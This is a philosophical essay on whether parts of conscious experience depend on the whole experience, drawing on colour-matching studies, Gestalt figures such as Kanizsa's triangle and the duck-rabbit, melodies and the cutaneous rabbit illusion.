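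They propose that greys vary in two dimensions, brightness and darkness, although most people assume there is only one, from black to white. The dark disc adds brightness to the ring and the light background adds darkness, and the two do not cancel out. When an observer lightens the second ring, she increases its brightness but reduces its darkness. With only this one control, she usually cannot match both.

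If this explanation is right, the procedure caused the failure, and a more flexible one might succeed. Vladusich and colleagues estimate that the influence of an edge grows with its length raised to the power 0.63, so an edge twice as long should have about 1.55 times the influence. If the brightness an edge adds is also proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of luminances across it, a disc with twice the circumference would need a ratio of about 2 to 1, instead of 3 to 1, to add the same brightness to the ring. If the background and the ring's outer edge stayed the same, a larger disc at about 15 candelas should then give the ring exactly the grey it had beside the smaller disc at 10, and the same grey would recur in visibly different surroundings. Neither of their experiments tested this, because both kept the ratio of the ring's inner and outer diameters at one to three.

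The two-dimensional account may be incomplete. In a second experiment, six people saw two displays in succession, for a second each, and rated how similar the rings looked. In one condition, the black and white areas swapped places between the displays. The model predicted a nearly perfect match for certain rings, but people still saw a difference. The experimenters mention that grey may have more than two dimensions. Each further dimension would make exact matches harder to find, but they would still be possible if the experimenter had enough ways to alter the display. The results would favour holism only if greys turned out to differ in as many ways as their surroundings do.

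Ekroll and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the odd effects of plain surrounds. Natural scenes seldom contain large uniform areas, except in thick fog, so they suggest that the visual system may treat a uniform area as a sign of fog or haze and interpret a faint patch as something seen through a veil. Later work by Faul and colleagues complicates this explanation. They found that the amount of colour variation in the surround matters much less than expected, and that two plain surrounds can produce basically the same effect. They still think that the splitting of colours can explain their main findings. If either explanation is right, the missing matches result from how human vision interprets faint contrasts. A creature with a different visual system might see the pale blue in the plain blue surround with no yellow in it.

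### Brown

Brown seems to depend on its surroundings. In ordinary conditions, people see it only when something brighter is also in view. A brown patch on a lit page may send the eye the same mixture of light as a dim orange lamp. Seen through a black-walled tube that hides the rest of the page, the patch looks orange or dark yellow.

An experiment by Bimler, Paramei and Izmailov (2008) shows the kind of process that is probably responsible, although brown was not its subject. Three people described the colour of a field of single-wavelength light using the words red, green, blue, yellow, white and black, alone or combined. The field stayed at 10 candelas per square metre, while a white ring around it ranged from 0.2 (fifty times dimmer) to 200 (twenty times brighter). When the experimenters used the descriptions to work out which stimuli looked alike, they needed separate dimensions for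 how blackish a colour looked and how saturated it was. It is natural to think of brown as a blackish orange or yellow, whose blackness comes from the brighter surroundings.

Suppose the rule has no exceptions, so that nobody ever sees brown without also seeing something brighter. Brown would then depend deeply on something brighter being present, though presumably not on whether it was white paper or a blue sky. An atomist could again choose larger atoms, counting the brown patch and its brighter neighbour as one basic part. That would be a large concession, because a single colour at a single place is the sort of thing Locke and Hume regarded as simple.

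A better question is what sort of necessity the rule has. The experimenter varies the light that reaches the eye, which has many effects on the nervous system, including the experience of a bright ring and the blackness of the field inside it. The light may produce these two effects separately, in which case the experience of the ring contributes nothing to the blackness. Someone who could produce the blackness in the brain without the experience of the ring would then give a person an experience of brown with nothing brighter in it. If the actual laws forbid that, brown depends deeply on a brighter neighbour in the contingent sense. The colour-naming data do not show whether the laws forbid it.

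Holists who want the stricter sense have to find something in brown itself that requires a brighter neighbour. Perhaps to look brown is, in part, to look darker than something else, in which case nothing could look brown on its own. One objection is that most people use the word "brown" for years without suspecting that it has anything to do with orange or with brighter surroundings, and a brown table does not seem to look brown by comparison. But this objection is good only if people would notice any such comparison that their experience contained.

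### How much introspection can settle

Reports of difference are better evidence than reports of sameness. An observer who can see that two patches differ in colour almost certainly has different experiences of them, but one who sees no difference may be missing one that is too small to notice. The fact that the grey wall seems unchanged when a sheet of paper covers part of it is therefore weaker evidence for atomism than the failed matches are for some form of holism. The failed matches also need careful interpretation, because two rings might be the same grey while one has a sharper edge, and an observer who rates the match as poor may be responding to the edge.

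The possibility of unnoticed differences does not favour holists either. They can say that covering part of the wall changed the rest very slightly, as James Wills would have expected, but the mere possibility is no reason to believe that it did. An atomist can equally say that there was no change. If people became better at comparing qualities, any difference they still missed would have to be smaller, but they could never prove that two qualities were exactly the same.

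Andrew Lee (2019), in *The Microstructure of Experience*, argues that introspection can miss much more than small differences. He holds that the qualities people can introspect may be made up of others that they cannot, much as a table is made up of molecules that nobody can see. He argues only that philosophers have been wrong to rule this out, and thinks that whether it is true is largely an empirical question that nobody can answer yet.

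He suggests that they rule it out mainly because they believe that anyone who introspects an experience is in a position to know which simpler experiences make it up. One of his counterexamples is *pain asymbolia*, a condition caused by damage to the posterior insula, a part of the brain. People with the condition report that they feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. On the standard interpretation, which some philosophers dispute, ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasant feeling, yet most people who introspect a pain take it to be simple. In another counterexample, someone stares at the centre of a mosaic of many small coloured squares. Her experience of the mosaic consists of experiences of its parts, but she cannot say exactly which experiences those are.

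If the standard interpretation of asymbolia is right, the case also counts against the converse of Hume's principle. Hume also thought that whatever we can separate we can distinguish. But brain damage separated the two components of pain before most people had distinguished them. This gives atomists some support, since it suggests that experience has separable elements nobody had noticed. The case does not show that the sensation feels exactly as it did when it was part of an ordinary pain, and few patients could be confident about whether it does.

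Dainton denies that experience has hidden parts. He says, in a passage Lee quotes, that an experienced object has only those parts "manifest in the experience itself". Lee replies that "appearance" can mean either what it is like to have an experience or what the subject is inclined to judge about it. In the first sense, hidden elements do appear, because they contribute to what the experience is like. They are hidden only in that the subject cannot pick them out.

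This weakens the case for ruling out hidden parts, but the mosaic is not a clear counterexample to Dainton. Each square is visible, and he could say that all of them are manifest even though nobody could list them. The covering test does not depend on who is right, because even a perfectly manifest part, such as the grey of the wall, could change unnoticed.

Hidden structure matters much more for complete deep dependence. Suppose that total experiences can vary continuously in a very large number of independent ways, while the colour at one spot can vary in only a few. Colour is usually taken to vary in three ways, though Vladusich and colleagues propose six. A theorem of topology rules out any continuous one-to-one mapping from a space into one with fewer dimensions. So if the colour at the spot varies continuously with the total experience, exactly the same colour must occur in at least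 two different total experiences.

A complete holist who thinks that each quality is tied to the exact character of its whole can avoid this conclusion by giving up continuity, or by claiming that the colour at a single spot varies in as many ways as the entire field. Nobody notices so much variety in a spot of colour, so nearly all of it would have to be hidden. Lee's argument allows for hidden variety but gives no reason to believe in it. Dainton's restriction to what is manifest rules it out, if the restriction covers qualities as well as parts. The theorem is no problem for more modest holists, since the two total experiences that share a brown might differ only in an ache in the knee, and both might contain something brighter than the brown.

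## Figures and the look of their parts

The same line in a drawing can look like the end of one group or the start of the next, and the same white area can look like a solid shape or a hole. These differences are harder to adjust than a shade of grey. Psychologists who studied them called an organised whole a *Gestalt*, German for "shape" or "form", and many of the best-known arguments for holism start from their drawings.

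### Two Gestalt schools

The Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels argued in 1890 that a form can survive a change in all its elements. His most famous example was a melody played in a new key, but the same is true of shapes. Four black dots at the corners of a square look square, and so do four red dots elsewhere on the page. Moving the black dots into a row removes the squareness, although the dots are the same. Ehrenfels concluded that the squareness is a further quality, which depends on the dots but is not one of them. In Graz, Alexius Meinong and his students developed a similar view, on which the mind produces the form from sensations without changing them.

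An atomist can accept all of this. On Ehrenfels's view, a person who sees the square experiences five things: the four dots and their squareness, a quality that depends on them. The squareness could not occur without elements of some sort, but it is not one of the basic parts. Each dot may look exactly as it would on an otherwise empty page.

Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler, the founders of the Berlin school of Gestalt psychology, rejected this division between fixed elements and an added form. In a 1924 summary quoted in Chudnoff's *Intellectual Gestalts*, Wertheimer described wholes in which "the part-processes are themselves determined by the intrinsic nature of the whole". If that is true of the square, each dot looks like a corner because of the square, and there are no unchanged dots to which the mind adds a form.

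Chudnoff notes that this formula needs a restriction. If belonging to the whole counts as one of the properties that the whole determines, the formula is trivially true of any whole with parts. The Gestalt psychologists did not rule out such cases because their main aim was to explain how things look.

### Explaining a look and saying what it is

Two drawings illustrate the kind of explanation they had in mind. In one, the outlines of two hexagons overlap, and the area they share is a diamond. In the other, a diamond sits inside a single hexagon. Most people see the first diamond as the place where two hexagons overlap and the second as a shape inside a hexagon. With some effort, people can see the first drawing as a diamond inside a single irregular, many-sided shape, but they seldom do so unprompted.

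The Gestalt psychologists explained this with their *law of Prägnanz*, which Koffka stated in 1935. According to the law, people organise what they see in as "good" a way as conditions allow. Koffka left "good" undefined but meant it to cover regularity, symmetry and simplicity. Two hexagons are simpler than one irregular polygon with a diamond in it, so people see two hexagons and an overlap. In the other drawing, one hexagon is simpler than two. Chudnoff calls such explanations downward, because a property of the whole, its simplicity, explains how a part looks. He leaves open whether the law is true.

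Even if a law of this kind were true, it would explain only why the diamond looks as it does. It would leave open whether something else could look the same for a different reason.

Aron Gurwitsch made a different claim, about what the part is. He spent his career bringing Gestalt theory into phenomenology, the study of the structure of experience founded by Edmund Husserl. In *The Field of Consciousness* (1964) he wrote that a part of a Gestalt "is what it is only as a constituent of the Gestalt-contexture" (the organised whole). On his view, the part is defined by its *functional significance*, the role it plays in the figure, such as being the left-hand member of a pair. The part exists only in that role, and it has the character that goes with the role only while it belongs to the figure.

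Watzl (2014), in *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*, illustrates holism in general with an image from the philosopher Franz Brentano. An indivisible sphere would still have two hemispheres, but they would exist only because the sphere did, whereas a heap of pebbles exists because the pebbles do. Gurwitsch thought that the parts of a Gestalt are like the hemispheres.

Chudnoff says that the Berlin psychologists accepted both the explanatory claim and Gurwitsch's, but he thinks that neither entails the other. Someone could hold that the whole explains how the diamond looks while denying that this look is possible only in such a whole. Fürst (2021), in *Phenomenal Holism and Cognitive Phenomenology*, makes a related distinction between weak holism, on which the parts of an experience affect one another causally, and strong holism, on which the relation between them is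 constitutive. Experiments on grouping can support a causal claim by changing the drawing and recording what people see, but Gurwitsch's claim needs a further argument.

### The drawings

Sprigge used a painted eye as an example. In a portrait, a few strokes of paint can look like an eye, perhaps a tired or amused one. If a viewer covers the rest of the face, the same strokes may look like nothing in particular.

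A viewer can see a row of six identical, evenly spaced upright strokes as two groups of three or as three pairs. The third stroke looks like the end of the first group when the viewer sees threes, and like the start of the second pair when the viewer sees pairs. Nothing on the paper changes when the viewer switches, and the stroke does not seem to get longer or blacker.

The Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa made another figure famous in the 1950s. It consists of three black discs at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge missing on the side that faces inwards. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete discs. The triangle seems to have edges even where the paper is blank, and it often looks whiter than the rest of the page. But any one of the discs, seen by itself, looks as if it has a piece cut out.

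No triangle is printed on the page, so the experience has a part that matches no part of the drawing. In his paper on Gurwitsch, Chudnoff therefore distinguishes two claims. It is doubtful that the printed figure explains the discs that make it up, but he finds it plausible that the experience of the figure explains the experience of each disc. He also thinks that an experience of three discs contains three experiences, because a person who sees the three discs in a certain way thereby sees each of them in a certain way. However, he believes that these three experiences are not separable.

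The last of these drawings uses equilateral triangles. Such a triangle can seem to point towards any of its corners. If one corner is at 3 o'clock, the others are at 7 and 11 o'clock, and with a little effort most people can make the triangle seem to point in each of these directions in turn. When several such triangles stand in a horizontal row, the leftmost one tends to look as if it points along the row, towards 3 o'clock.

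These examples show that how a part looks can vary with the whole, which an atomist can accept. The holist needs to show that some of these looks could not occur anywhere else.

### The argument from imagination

Chudnoff tries to show this by asking his readers to perform an experiment. They are to attend to the part of their experience that presents the diamond in the two-hexagon drawing, take its phenomenal character, and try to imagine that character occurring alone or in a very different whole. His argument then has three steps:

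1. Nobody can imagine this character outside a whole largely similar to the experience of the two hexagons.
2. If nobody can imagine something, that is evidence that it is impossible.
3. So there is evidence that this character can occur only in such a whole, which is deep dependence.

He makes the same case for the disc that seems to lie behind a triangle and for the triangle that seems to hover above the discs.

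The second step is the counterpart of Hume's principle that whatever we clearly conceive is possible. Neither principle entails the other, but Hume relied on both. In the *Treatise* he wrote that we can form no idea of a mountain without a valley, and therefore regard it as impossible. The mountain is a good example for Chudnoff, because our failure to conceive of it seems to reveal an impossibility. Other failures are weaker evidence. People cannot picture a four-dimensional space, although mathematicians describe such spaces without contradiction, and someone blind from birth may be unable to imagine red.

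Chudnoff claims only that the failure is evidence, so one bad case does not refute him. But the strength of the evidence depends on what else could explain the failure. People probably imagine drawings with much of the same machinery that they use to see them. If this machinery produces the look of an overlap only when it has represented two shapes, people will always imagine the shapes along with the look. They would then fail the test even if a neuroscientist could produce the look without the shapes. The failure would be evidence of how human vision works, which supports contingent dependence at most.

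The first step raises a different problem, because it is unclear what one is supposed to imagine. One can easily imagine a diamond of the same size, with the same thin outline and white interior, on an empty page. According to Chudnoff, what is missing is that the diamond looks like an overlap. His critics question whether that look belongs to the part, or whether anything that does belong to it is found only in this sort of whole.

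### Looking for the same look elsewhere

Dainton argued in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000) that many supposed cases of deep dependence, such as the pointing triangle, are shallow at most. The row makes the leftmost triangle seem to point to the right. But a triangle on its own can also seem to point to the right, so the same look can occur in a very different whole.

Chudnoff replies that the two experiences may represent the same thing and still differ in character. Both represent an equilateral triangle that points to the right, but they may do so under different *modes of presentation*, or ways of presenting the same property. Someone looking at the single triangle may experience it as pointing to 3 o'clock, while someone looking at the row may experience the leftmost triangle as pointing along the row's axis of symmetry. In this drawing the two directions coincide, much as "north" and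 "towards the church" may pick out the same direction for someone standing south of a church. Chudnoff also allows that the experiences might differ in some way unrelated to what they represent.

The reply shows only that Dainton has not proved an exact match. Chudnoff still needs a reason to think that no match is possible.

His own suggestion also makes it easier to find one. Suppose the triangle in the row does look as if it points along a line of symmetry in its surroundings. If someone erased the other triangles and printed the remaining one in the middle of a long horizontal stripe, it might seem to point along the stripe in the same way. The triangle's look would still depend on its being part of a whole, but only a whole of a very broad kind, in which something around the triangle has a direction. To restore a narrower dependence, the holist would have to say that pointing along a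 row of triangles looks different from pointing along a stripe, and that the difference belongs to the triangle and not just to the row or the stripe.

Bayne made a similar objection in a 2001 review of Dainton's book. He suggested cutting out the white triangle that one seems to see among the discs and placing it on almost any solid background. He thought one would surely then have the same type of experience of a white triangle, in a markedly different setting.

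Chudnoff carried out the suggestion by printing a white triangle on a black patch. He agrees that both experiences represent white triangles, but he thinks they differ in other ways. He appeals again to modes of presentation, and he also points out that the triangle among the discs seems to hover above them, whereas the triangle on the black patch looks like a hole cut in the black. He is right that the experiences don't match in this last respect, and most readers can check this for themselves.

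However, a black patch is only one possible background for a real triangle. A triangle of white card, held just above a black table so that it casts a small shadow, looks white, triangular and in front of the table. The illusory triangle may still look different, since its edges are faint and it is only slightly whiter than the page. But these are differences in contrast and sharpness, and an artist could try to copy them by making a slightly whiter triangle with very faint edges on a page without discs. The match might not be perfect, but faint edges do not seem to require black discs.

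The same argument applies to the disc that seems to lie behind the triangle. In the paper on Gurwitsch, Chudnoff says it seems that the experience of the bottom left disc could not have its exact character without the experiences of the other two. But if someone draws one whole disc and lays a white paper triangle over a wedge of it, the disc looks complete and partly hidden behind the triangle, with no other discs in view. The other two discs helped to produce this look in Kanizsa's figure, because without them nobody would have seen a triangle, but they do not seem necessary for it. If the look depends deeply on anything, it depends on the appearance of something in front of the disc.

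### Whether the overlap belongs to the diamond

That remaining dependence may be real, but it is not clear that it concerns the character of a part. Something that looks like a disc behind another thing looks related to that thing. Something that looks like an overlap also looks related to other things, because an experience that presents the diamond as an overlap has to present, or at least suggest, two things that overlap.

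The same issue arises with a family photograph. A boy stands between a taller brother and a shorter one, and he looks like the one of middle height among his brothers. Nobody can imagine him looking that way with no brothers in the picture, because the description "of middle height among his brothers" includes them. It does not follow that his face, clothes or apparent height depend on theirs.

The point can be put in the notation used earlier for deep dependence. Let Lx mean that an experience *x* presents a diamond with exactly this shape, size and colour. Let Ox mean that *x* presents it as the overlap of two larger shapes, and Rx that *x* occurs together with an experience of two such shapes. The result of the experiment in imagination supports the claim

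□∀x(if Lx and Ox, then Rx).

But perhaps Ox alone is enough for Rx, because nothing can look like an overlap of two shapes unless the shapes appear too. In that case the claim is true for a reason unrelated to Lx, and the diamond's shape, size and colour might occur anywhere. This resembles the trivial case in which the sound of the bell includes being heard together with a tree.

Dainton makes the related charge that people who try the experiment mistakenly attend to the character of the whole experience. They then find that they cannot imagine the whole figure's character occurring in a different whole, which is unsurprising and shows nothing about the character of a part.

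Chudnoff answers that Dainton gives no reason to expect such a mistake. People can pick out the part by a simple description, "the part of our experience that presents a diamond shape", and then think about its phenomenal character. He admits that isolating the part in imagination may be harder. But that could only mean imagining it in isolation, and if Dainton thinks people cannot do this, he has granted the argument's main premise.

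This is an effective answer to the charge as Dainton put it, because people do not generally confuse a diamond with the drawing that contains it. A weaker version survives, because even when someone has the right part in mind, "its phenomenal character" may or may not include the part's apparent relations to the hexagons. People can imagine the character in isolation if it leaves those relations out, but not if it includes them. In the second case, an atomist could have predicted that people would fail. The atomist can treat the look of overlap as Ehrenfels treated squareness, as a quality that belongs to the diamond and the hexagons together.

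Chudnoff would reject this division. He assumes that differences in what the two experiences of the diamond represent are differences in their phenomenal character. So if the part of the experience that presents the diamond represents it as an overlap, the look of overlap belongs to that part. This fits how the drawing strikes many people, who seem to see two layers in the diamond itself and not merely a diamond with hexagons around it.

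If the layers appear within the diamond, there may be other ways to produce them. Someone who looks through a diamond-shaped hole at two sheets of gauze, one a little behind the other, can see two layers without seeing any hexagons. This is a difficulty for the holist, because the more a look is confined to the diamond itself, the easier it is to think of other surroundings in which it might occur, while there is less reason to regard a look as the diamond's own the more it involves the hexagons. Some drawings might still contain a deeply dependent part, since a quality could be local and yet impossible to reproduce in other surroundings, but the look of overlap is not a clear example of such a quality.

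The six strokes are even weaker evidence. "End of a group" describes a stroke's place among its neighbours. If the gap after the third stroke also looked a little wider when the viewer saw groups of three, that would be a local change in how the gap looked, and a drawing with a slightly wider gap might look the same. Sprigge's painted eye does not clearly show deep dependence either. The strokes may need a face around them to look like an eye, but a detailed drawing of a single eye also looks like an eye, and can look tired. Nobody has shown that the tired look of the painted eye is exactly like that of the drawn one, so a holist can still claim that they differ.

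### The duck-rabbit

The American psychologist Joseph Jastrow published the duck-rabbit in 1899, and Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous among philosophers. It is a drawing of a head with two long projections on one side. A viewer can see the projections as a duck's bill or as the ears of a rabbit facing the opposite way. Like the six strokes, the drawing stays the same when the viewer's experience changes.

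A holist can argue that the projections look like a bill when they are part of a duck and like ears when they are part of a rabbit, so the look of the part depends on the look of the whole. This argument works only if visual experience represents kinds of thing, such as ducks and bills. Susanna Siegel and others have defended that view, but it remains controversial. Some philosophers think that visual experience represents only such things as colours, shapes, positions and movements, and that people recognise ducks by judging what they see. On their view, the visual experience of the projections could be exactly the same before and after the switch, and the change would lie in the viewer's judgement, or in the mental images and feelings that go with it.

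Part of the switch does not depend on the assumption. The head seems to face one way and then the other, and the triangles suggest that a shape can seem to point in a direction without being a shape of anything in particular. This change in direction raises the same question as the triangles, and it is no harder to imagine another drawing that faces the same way.

The art historian Ernst Gombrich thought that nobody could experience both aspects at once, but Dainton reports that he can. If he is right about his own experience, looking like a bill does not require a whole that looks only like a duck. The projections can look like a bill and like ears together, as one would expect if each aspect were added to a visual experience of the lines that stays much the same. His report would not refute a more cautious holist, who says only that nothing in this drawing looks like a bill unless the whole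 looks at least partly like a duck. He may also be switching between the aspects very quickly, and introspection might not reveal the difference.

Another weakness of the duck-rabbit as evidence is that the look of the whole head and the look of the projections change together when a viewer switches from duck to rabbit. With the Müller-Lyer figure, by contrast, an experimenter can change the fins and leave the line alone. In the duck-rabbit, the new whole may change the part, a new way of seeing the part may change the whole, or a shift of attention may change both. Watzl cites Koffka's 1922 observation that the part of a scene one attends to usually stands out as the figure, so attention is a serious rival to the holist's explanation.

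### Experiences that form no figure

Dainton argues that even if all these difficulties could be overcome, and some parts of some figures depended deeply on the figure, the result would not extend to every experience. His example is a person who feels a tingle in one toe, tastes cheese and has an image of the Eiffel Tower, all at the same time. These experiences are co-conscious, but they do not make up a shape, a group or a pattern. The tingle is not related to the taste of cheese in the way a stroke is related to its pair. An argument from figures therefore gives no reason to think that the tingle owes its character to the taste of cheese, and it supports partial holism at most.

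Watzl distinguishes the two sorts of togetherness in the same way. As he began his paper, he was hearing jazz, seeing letters, touching a keyboard, feeling an itch, thinking about consciousness and enjoying a good mood. There was something it was like to have all of these together, and in that sense they formed a unified experience, though not a single Gestalt or a coherent story.

Gurwitsch thought he could include even such cases by using a different figure as his model. This was the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin's drawing of a white vase whose sides are also the profiles of two black faces. A viewer sees either the vase in front of a black background or the faces in front of a white one. Gurwitsch held that the vase, unlike the corner disc in Kanizsa's figure, seems movable. It could appear on another background "without any impairment of its phenomenal identity".

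Chudnoff takes this to concede less to the atomist than it seems to. He distinguishes the *content* of an experience, which is how it represents things as being, from the *manner* in which it represents them. On his reading, the same content, a white vase, can appear on different backgrounds, but the particular background fixes how the vase stands out. The manner of the vase experience would then depend on the whole, though its content would not. He agrees with Dainton that most total experiences are not like the three discs. The content of a stray thought, for example, hardly depends on everything else the person is experiencing, though its manner might.

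Gurwitsch divided every total experience into three regions. The *theme* is whatever absorbs the person, the *thematic field* contains what she experiences as relevant to it, and the *margin* contains everything else. When someone looks at a house, the house may be the theme, its surroundings the thematic field, and a passing thought about politics part of the margin. Chudnoff turns this into an argument for complete holism by ordering experiences according to how central they are to the theme:

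1. An experience has its place in the order because of its connections to other experiences.
2. Any two experiences in a total experience are connected, either directly, because one is more central than the other, or through a chain of such links.
3. An experience has its character partly because of its place in the order.
4. So it has its character partly because of its connections to every other experience.
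5. An experience has its character essentially, so it depends for its existence on the total experience it belongs to.

The tingle, the cheese and the Eiffel Tower do not form a figure, but one of them may be the theme and the others may be marginal, so the argument would apply to them.

Chudnoff infers step 2 from the claim that the order has most central and least central members, but it does not follow from that claim alone. An order can have both and still consist of two separate chains, such as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, *e*, *f*, with no link between *a* and *d*. He can easily fix this by adding that every experience in the theme is more central than every experience in the margin, which is surely what he intends.

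A more serious gap lies between steps 3 and 4. Suppose the tower is the theme, the tingle is marginal, and an equally marginal taste of apple replaces the taste of cheese. The tingle keeps its place in the order, so the argument gives no reason to think that it feels any different. An experience may need other experiences alongside it in order to be marginal, but it does not need these particular ones. The argument also concerns only how the tingle appears, not its intensity or quality, and Dainton's question was about local qualities of that kind.

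Watzl accepts that attention organises consciousness into centre and periphery, and he thinks the argument is probably the best case for holism. He still finds it inconclusive, because it works only on some ways of individuating experiences. The dependence follows quickly if a central tingle and a marginal one count as different experiences simply because they differ in centrality, but not if the same experience of the tingle could move from the margin to the centre. Watzl doubts that there is an objectively right way to count. The same problem affected the attempt to settle the dispute by counting tokens.

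Gurwitsch tried to find one structure that covers everything a person experiences at a time. Wiese (2017), in *Experienced Wholeness*, gives up that aim. He thinks people experience many wholes at once, often one inside another, as a stroke belongs to a pair and the pair to a row. He also thinks wholeness comes in degrees, and that a group of objects is a weaker whole than each object in it. He calls this a phenomenal holism, although he says it differs in crucial ways from Dainton's and Chudnoff's views.

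According to Wiese, the parts of these wholes are connected because people experience regularities. He defines a connecting regularity as a variable that helps to predict several other variables at once, and the better it predicts them, the stronger the whole. If eight of ten dots on a screen drift to the left together while the other two wander at random, the direction of the drift predicts where each of the eight will be next, but not where the other two will be. On his account, one would expect the eight to look like a whole, with the other two left out or belonging only to a larger and looser whole, such as everything on the screen. Attention can also partly influence how strong a whole is.

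This approach suits Dainton's example better than a theory that allows only one kind of whole. The taste of cheese barely helps to predict the tingle in the toe, so the two should form at most a weak whole. Wiese also allows that a person may experience the world, or herself, as connected to everything else she experiences. The taste and the tingle would then both be connected to her, even if barely to each other.

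However, the account does not make the parts deeply dependent. The drift of the eight dots explains why they look like a group, but a single dot could drift to the left at the same speed on an empty screen. Wertheimer and Ehrenfels would have disagreed about whether it would look exactly the same there, and we cannot settle that question by measuring how strongly the dots belong together.

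## Melodies, sentences and proofs

A tune, like a group of drifting dots, exists only over a stretch of time. Near the end of a song in C major, a singer holds a B and then settles on C. The B sounds restless, as if it had to move up a step, and the C sounds final. The same B does not sound restless on its own, and at the end of a song in B major it would sound final. Wertheimer used this contrast in his 1924 summary, where he said that the "flesh and blood of a tone" depends on its role in the melody.

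An atomist will ask which quality of the note depends on the melody. Its pitch doesn't seem to, since a person with absolute pitch can name the B in either song. Its restlessness does, but many other melodies in C major contain a B that sounds restless in much the same way. So if the restlessness depends deeply on anything, it depends on something as broad as the listener's sense of the key. The atomist may also deny that the restlessness belongs to the note. To sound restless is to sound as if something else must follow, so the restlessness may be a quality of a whole stretch of melody, just as squareness, for Ehrenfels, is a quality of four dots together.

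James gave a simpler example in the *Principles*. When thunder breaks a silence, he wrote, we hear not pure thunder but "thunder-breaking-upon-silence-and-contrasting-with-it". He thought the same thunder would feel quite different if it continued earlier thunder, because the feeling of the thunder is also a feeling of the silence as just gone.

The silence may affect how the thunder sounds in two ways. First, a clap may sound louder after a silence than after another clap. This dependence is shallow, because a stronger clap in the middle of a storm could presumably sound just as loud. Second, the thunder may sound like a break in a silence, which it can't do unless it seems to follow one. But that requirement may come only from describing the thunder as a break, as it did with the boy of middle height among his brothers. The rumble and loudness of the thunder might be the same with no silence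 before it. An atomist can add that the listener briefly remembers the quiet while hearing the thunder, and that James has described two experiences as one.

### Over time and at a time

A total experience contains only what someone experiences together at one time, so a three-minute song is not a total experience. Evidence that a note depends on its melody therefore does not by itself show that the sound of a bell depends on the sight of a tree. Chuard (2022), in *Experiential holism in time*, treats holism over time and holism at a time as largely independent, so that a philosopher can accept either and reject the other. For example, a philosopher might think that the sound of the bell depends on everything else the listener experiences at that moment but not on what she heard a second ago, or that each note depends on the rest of the tune but would sound the same whether or not a tree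 was in view.

For Chuard's atomist, a longer experience is just a succession of very short ones, and the relations between them help to determine its character. Several claims that sound holistic are compatible with this view. Perhaps no experience of a hundredth of a second could occur alone, because processes in the brain take time, but such brief experiences could still determine the character of any longer experience they make up. Ehrenfels's example of a melody played in a new key is also compatible with atomism, because each set of notes may still determine which melody it makes.

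Chuard mainly argues that holists often overlook a simpler explanation of their examples, which is that one part of an experience may affect another without the whole affecting either. The notes that establish C major may make the B sound restless when it arrives. If the singer stops there, the song never reaches its end, but the B has already sounded restless. He compares this to a house in which one wall holds up the wall next to it and still does so after the rest of the house has collapsed.

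Chuard gives the same answer to an argument by the philosopher Ian Phillips about the hands of a clock. The second hand turns through 6 degrees a second and never looks still. The hour hand turns through 30 degrees an hour and never looks as if it is moving. Suppose that we can't see a turn of 0.06 degrees. The hour hand takes about seven seconds to turn that far, and we see no movement. The second hand turns that far in a hundredth of a second, yet it doesn't look still during that time. Phillips concludes that we experience the second hand as moving during such a short interval only because the interval belongs to a longer one, of perhaps a third or half a second, in which the hand visibly moves. Chuard replies that the preceding moments of experience are enough. They have already presented the hand in visibly different places, and this may be why we experience it as continuing to move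 in the next moment.

This reply defends atomism as Chuard defines it, which allows parts to affect one another, but it does not by itself show that the B could sound the same in other surroundings. If a B could sound restless in exactly this way only after notes that establish C major, its sound would depend deeply on those notes, even if it did not depend on the rest of the song. The atomist must also claim that something else could have produced the same restlessness. This is plausible, because a listener who vividly imagines the C major scale before hearing a B may find the B just as restless.

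### A tune that has not finished

Some holists insist that the entire extended experience determines its parts. Chuard asks when it could do so. Take a phrase of five notes, and suppose that the experience of the whole phrase gives the third note some quality:

1. One thing can determine another at a given time only if both have fully occurred by then.
2. When the listener hears the third note, the experience of the whole phrase has not fully occurred.
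3. So the experience of the whole phrase cannot yet determine how the third note sounds.

Another difficulty is that once the phrase is over, the third note belongs to several wholes, namely the experience of the first three notes, of the first four and of all five. If the experience of the first three is enough to give the note its quality, the longer experiences are not needed. But the experience of the first three notes is also a part of the experience of the phrase, so one part of that experience would be affecting another.

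A holist can reject the first premise. Whether an action was right may depend on its later consequences, and perhaps the quality of the third note depends in the same way on the fifth. Chuard accepts that such dependence is possible in general, but objects that it does not fit what we believe about brains. Suppose that a magnetic pulse disrupts the listener's brain just after the processes responsible for hearing the third note are complete. The pulse might prevent her from hearing the fourth and fifth notes, but it comes too late to prevent those processes, so it seems that she would still have heard the third note just as she did. To deny this, a holist would have to say either that brain processes do not work by ordinary causes or that they do not settle what a person experiences at the time.

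This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the end of a song determines how its opening sounds at the time. It is less serious for shorter wholes, because nobody knows exactly how long the brain takes to produce the experience of a sound after it reaches the ear. If the brain took a third of a second, it could use whatever arrived in the meantime.

### Taps that hop up the arm

An illusion on the skin suggests that the brain does something like this. The psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described it in 1972 and called it the cutaneous rabbit. They placed mechanical tappers at widely separated points on a person's arm. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, describing the experiments in 1992, gave the example of five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, 50 to 200 milliseconds apart. People reported that the taps moved up the arm in even steps,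 as if a small animal were hopping along it, although nothing touched the skin between the tappers. The hopping seemed to begin with the second tap. But when the experimenters tapped only the wrist, people felt all five taps there.

Where people say they felt the second tap depends on later taps. With 50 milliseconds between taps, the first tap near the elbow comes 200 milliseconds after the second tap at the wrist. Perhaps the person feels the second tap only after the brain has registered the tap near the elbow. Or perhaps she feels it at the wrist straight away, and the brain then replaces her memory of where it was. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could decide between these accounts, and that over such short times there is no fact about which is correct.

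Neither account requires a later experience to change an earlier one. If the experience is delayed, the second tap feels displaced because of a signal that reached the brain before the experience began. If the memory is replaced, the original experience is unchanged. The atomist can therefore accept either account, though in some cases the delay would have to be uncomfortably long. If the second tap still felt displaced when the taps were 200 milliseconds apart, the experience would have to be delayed by 800 milliseconds, until the tap near the elbow, and people can press a button in response to a touch much faster than that.

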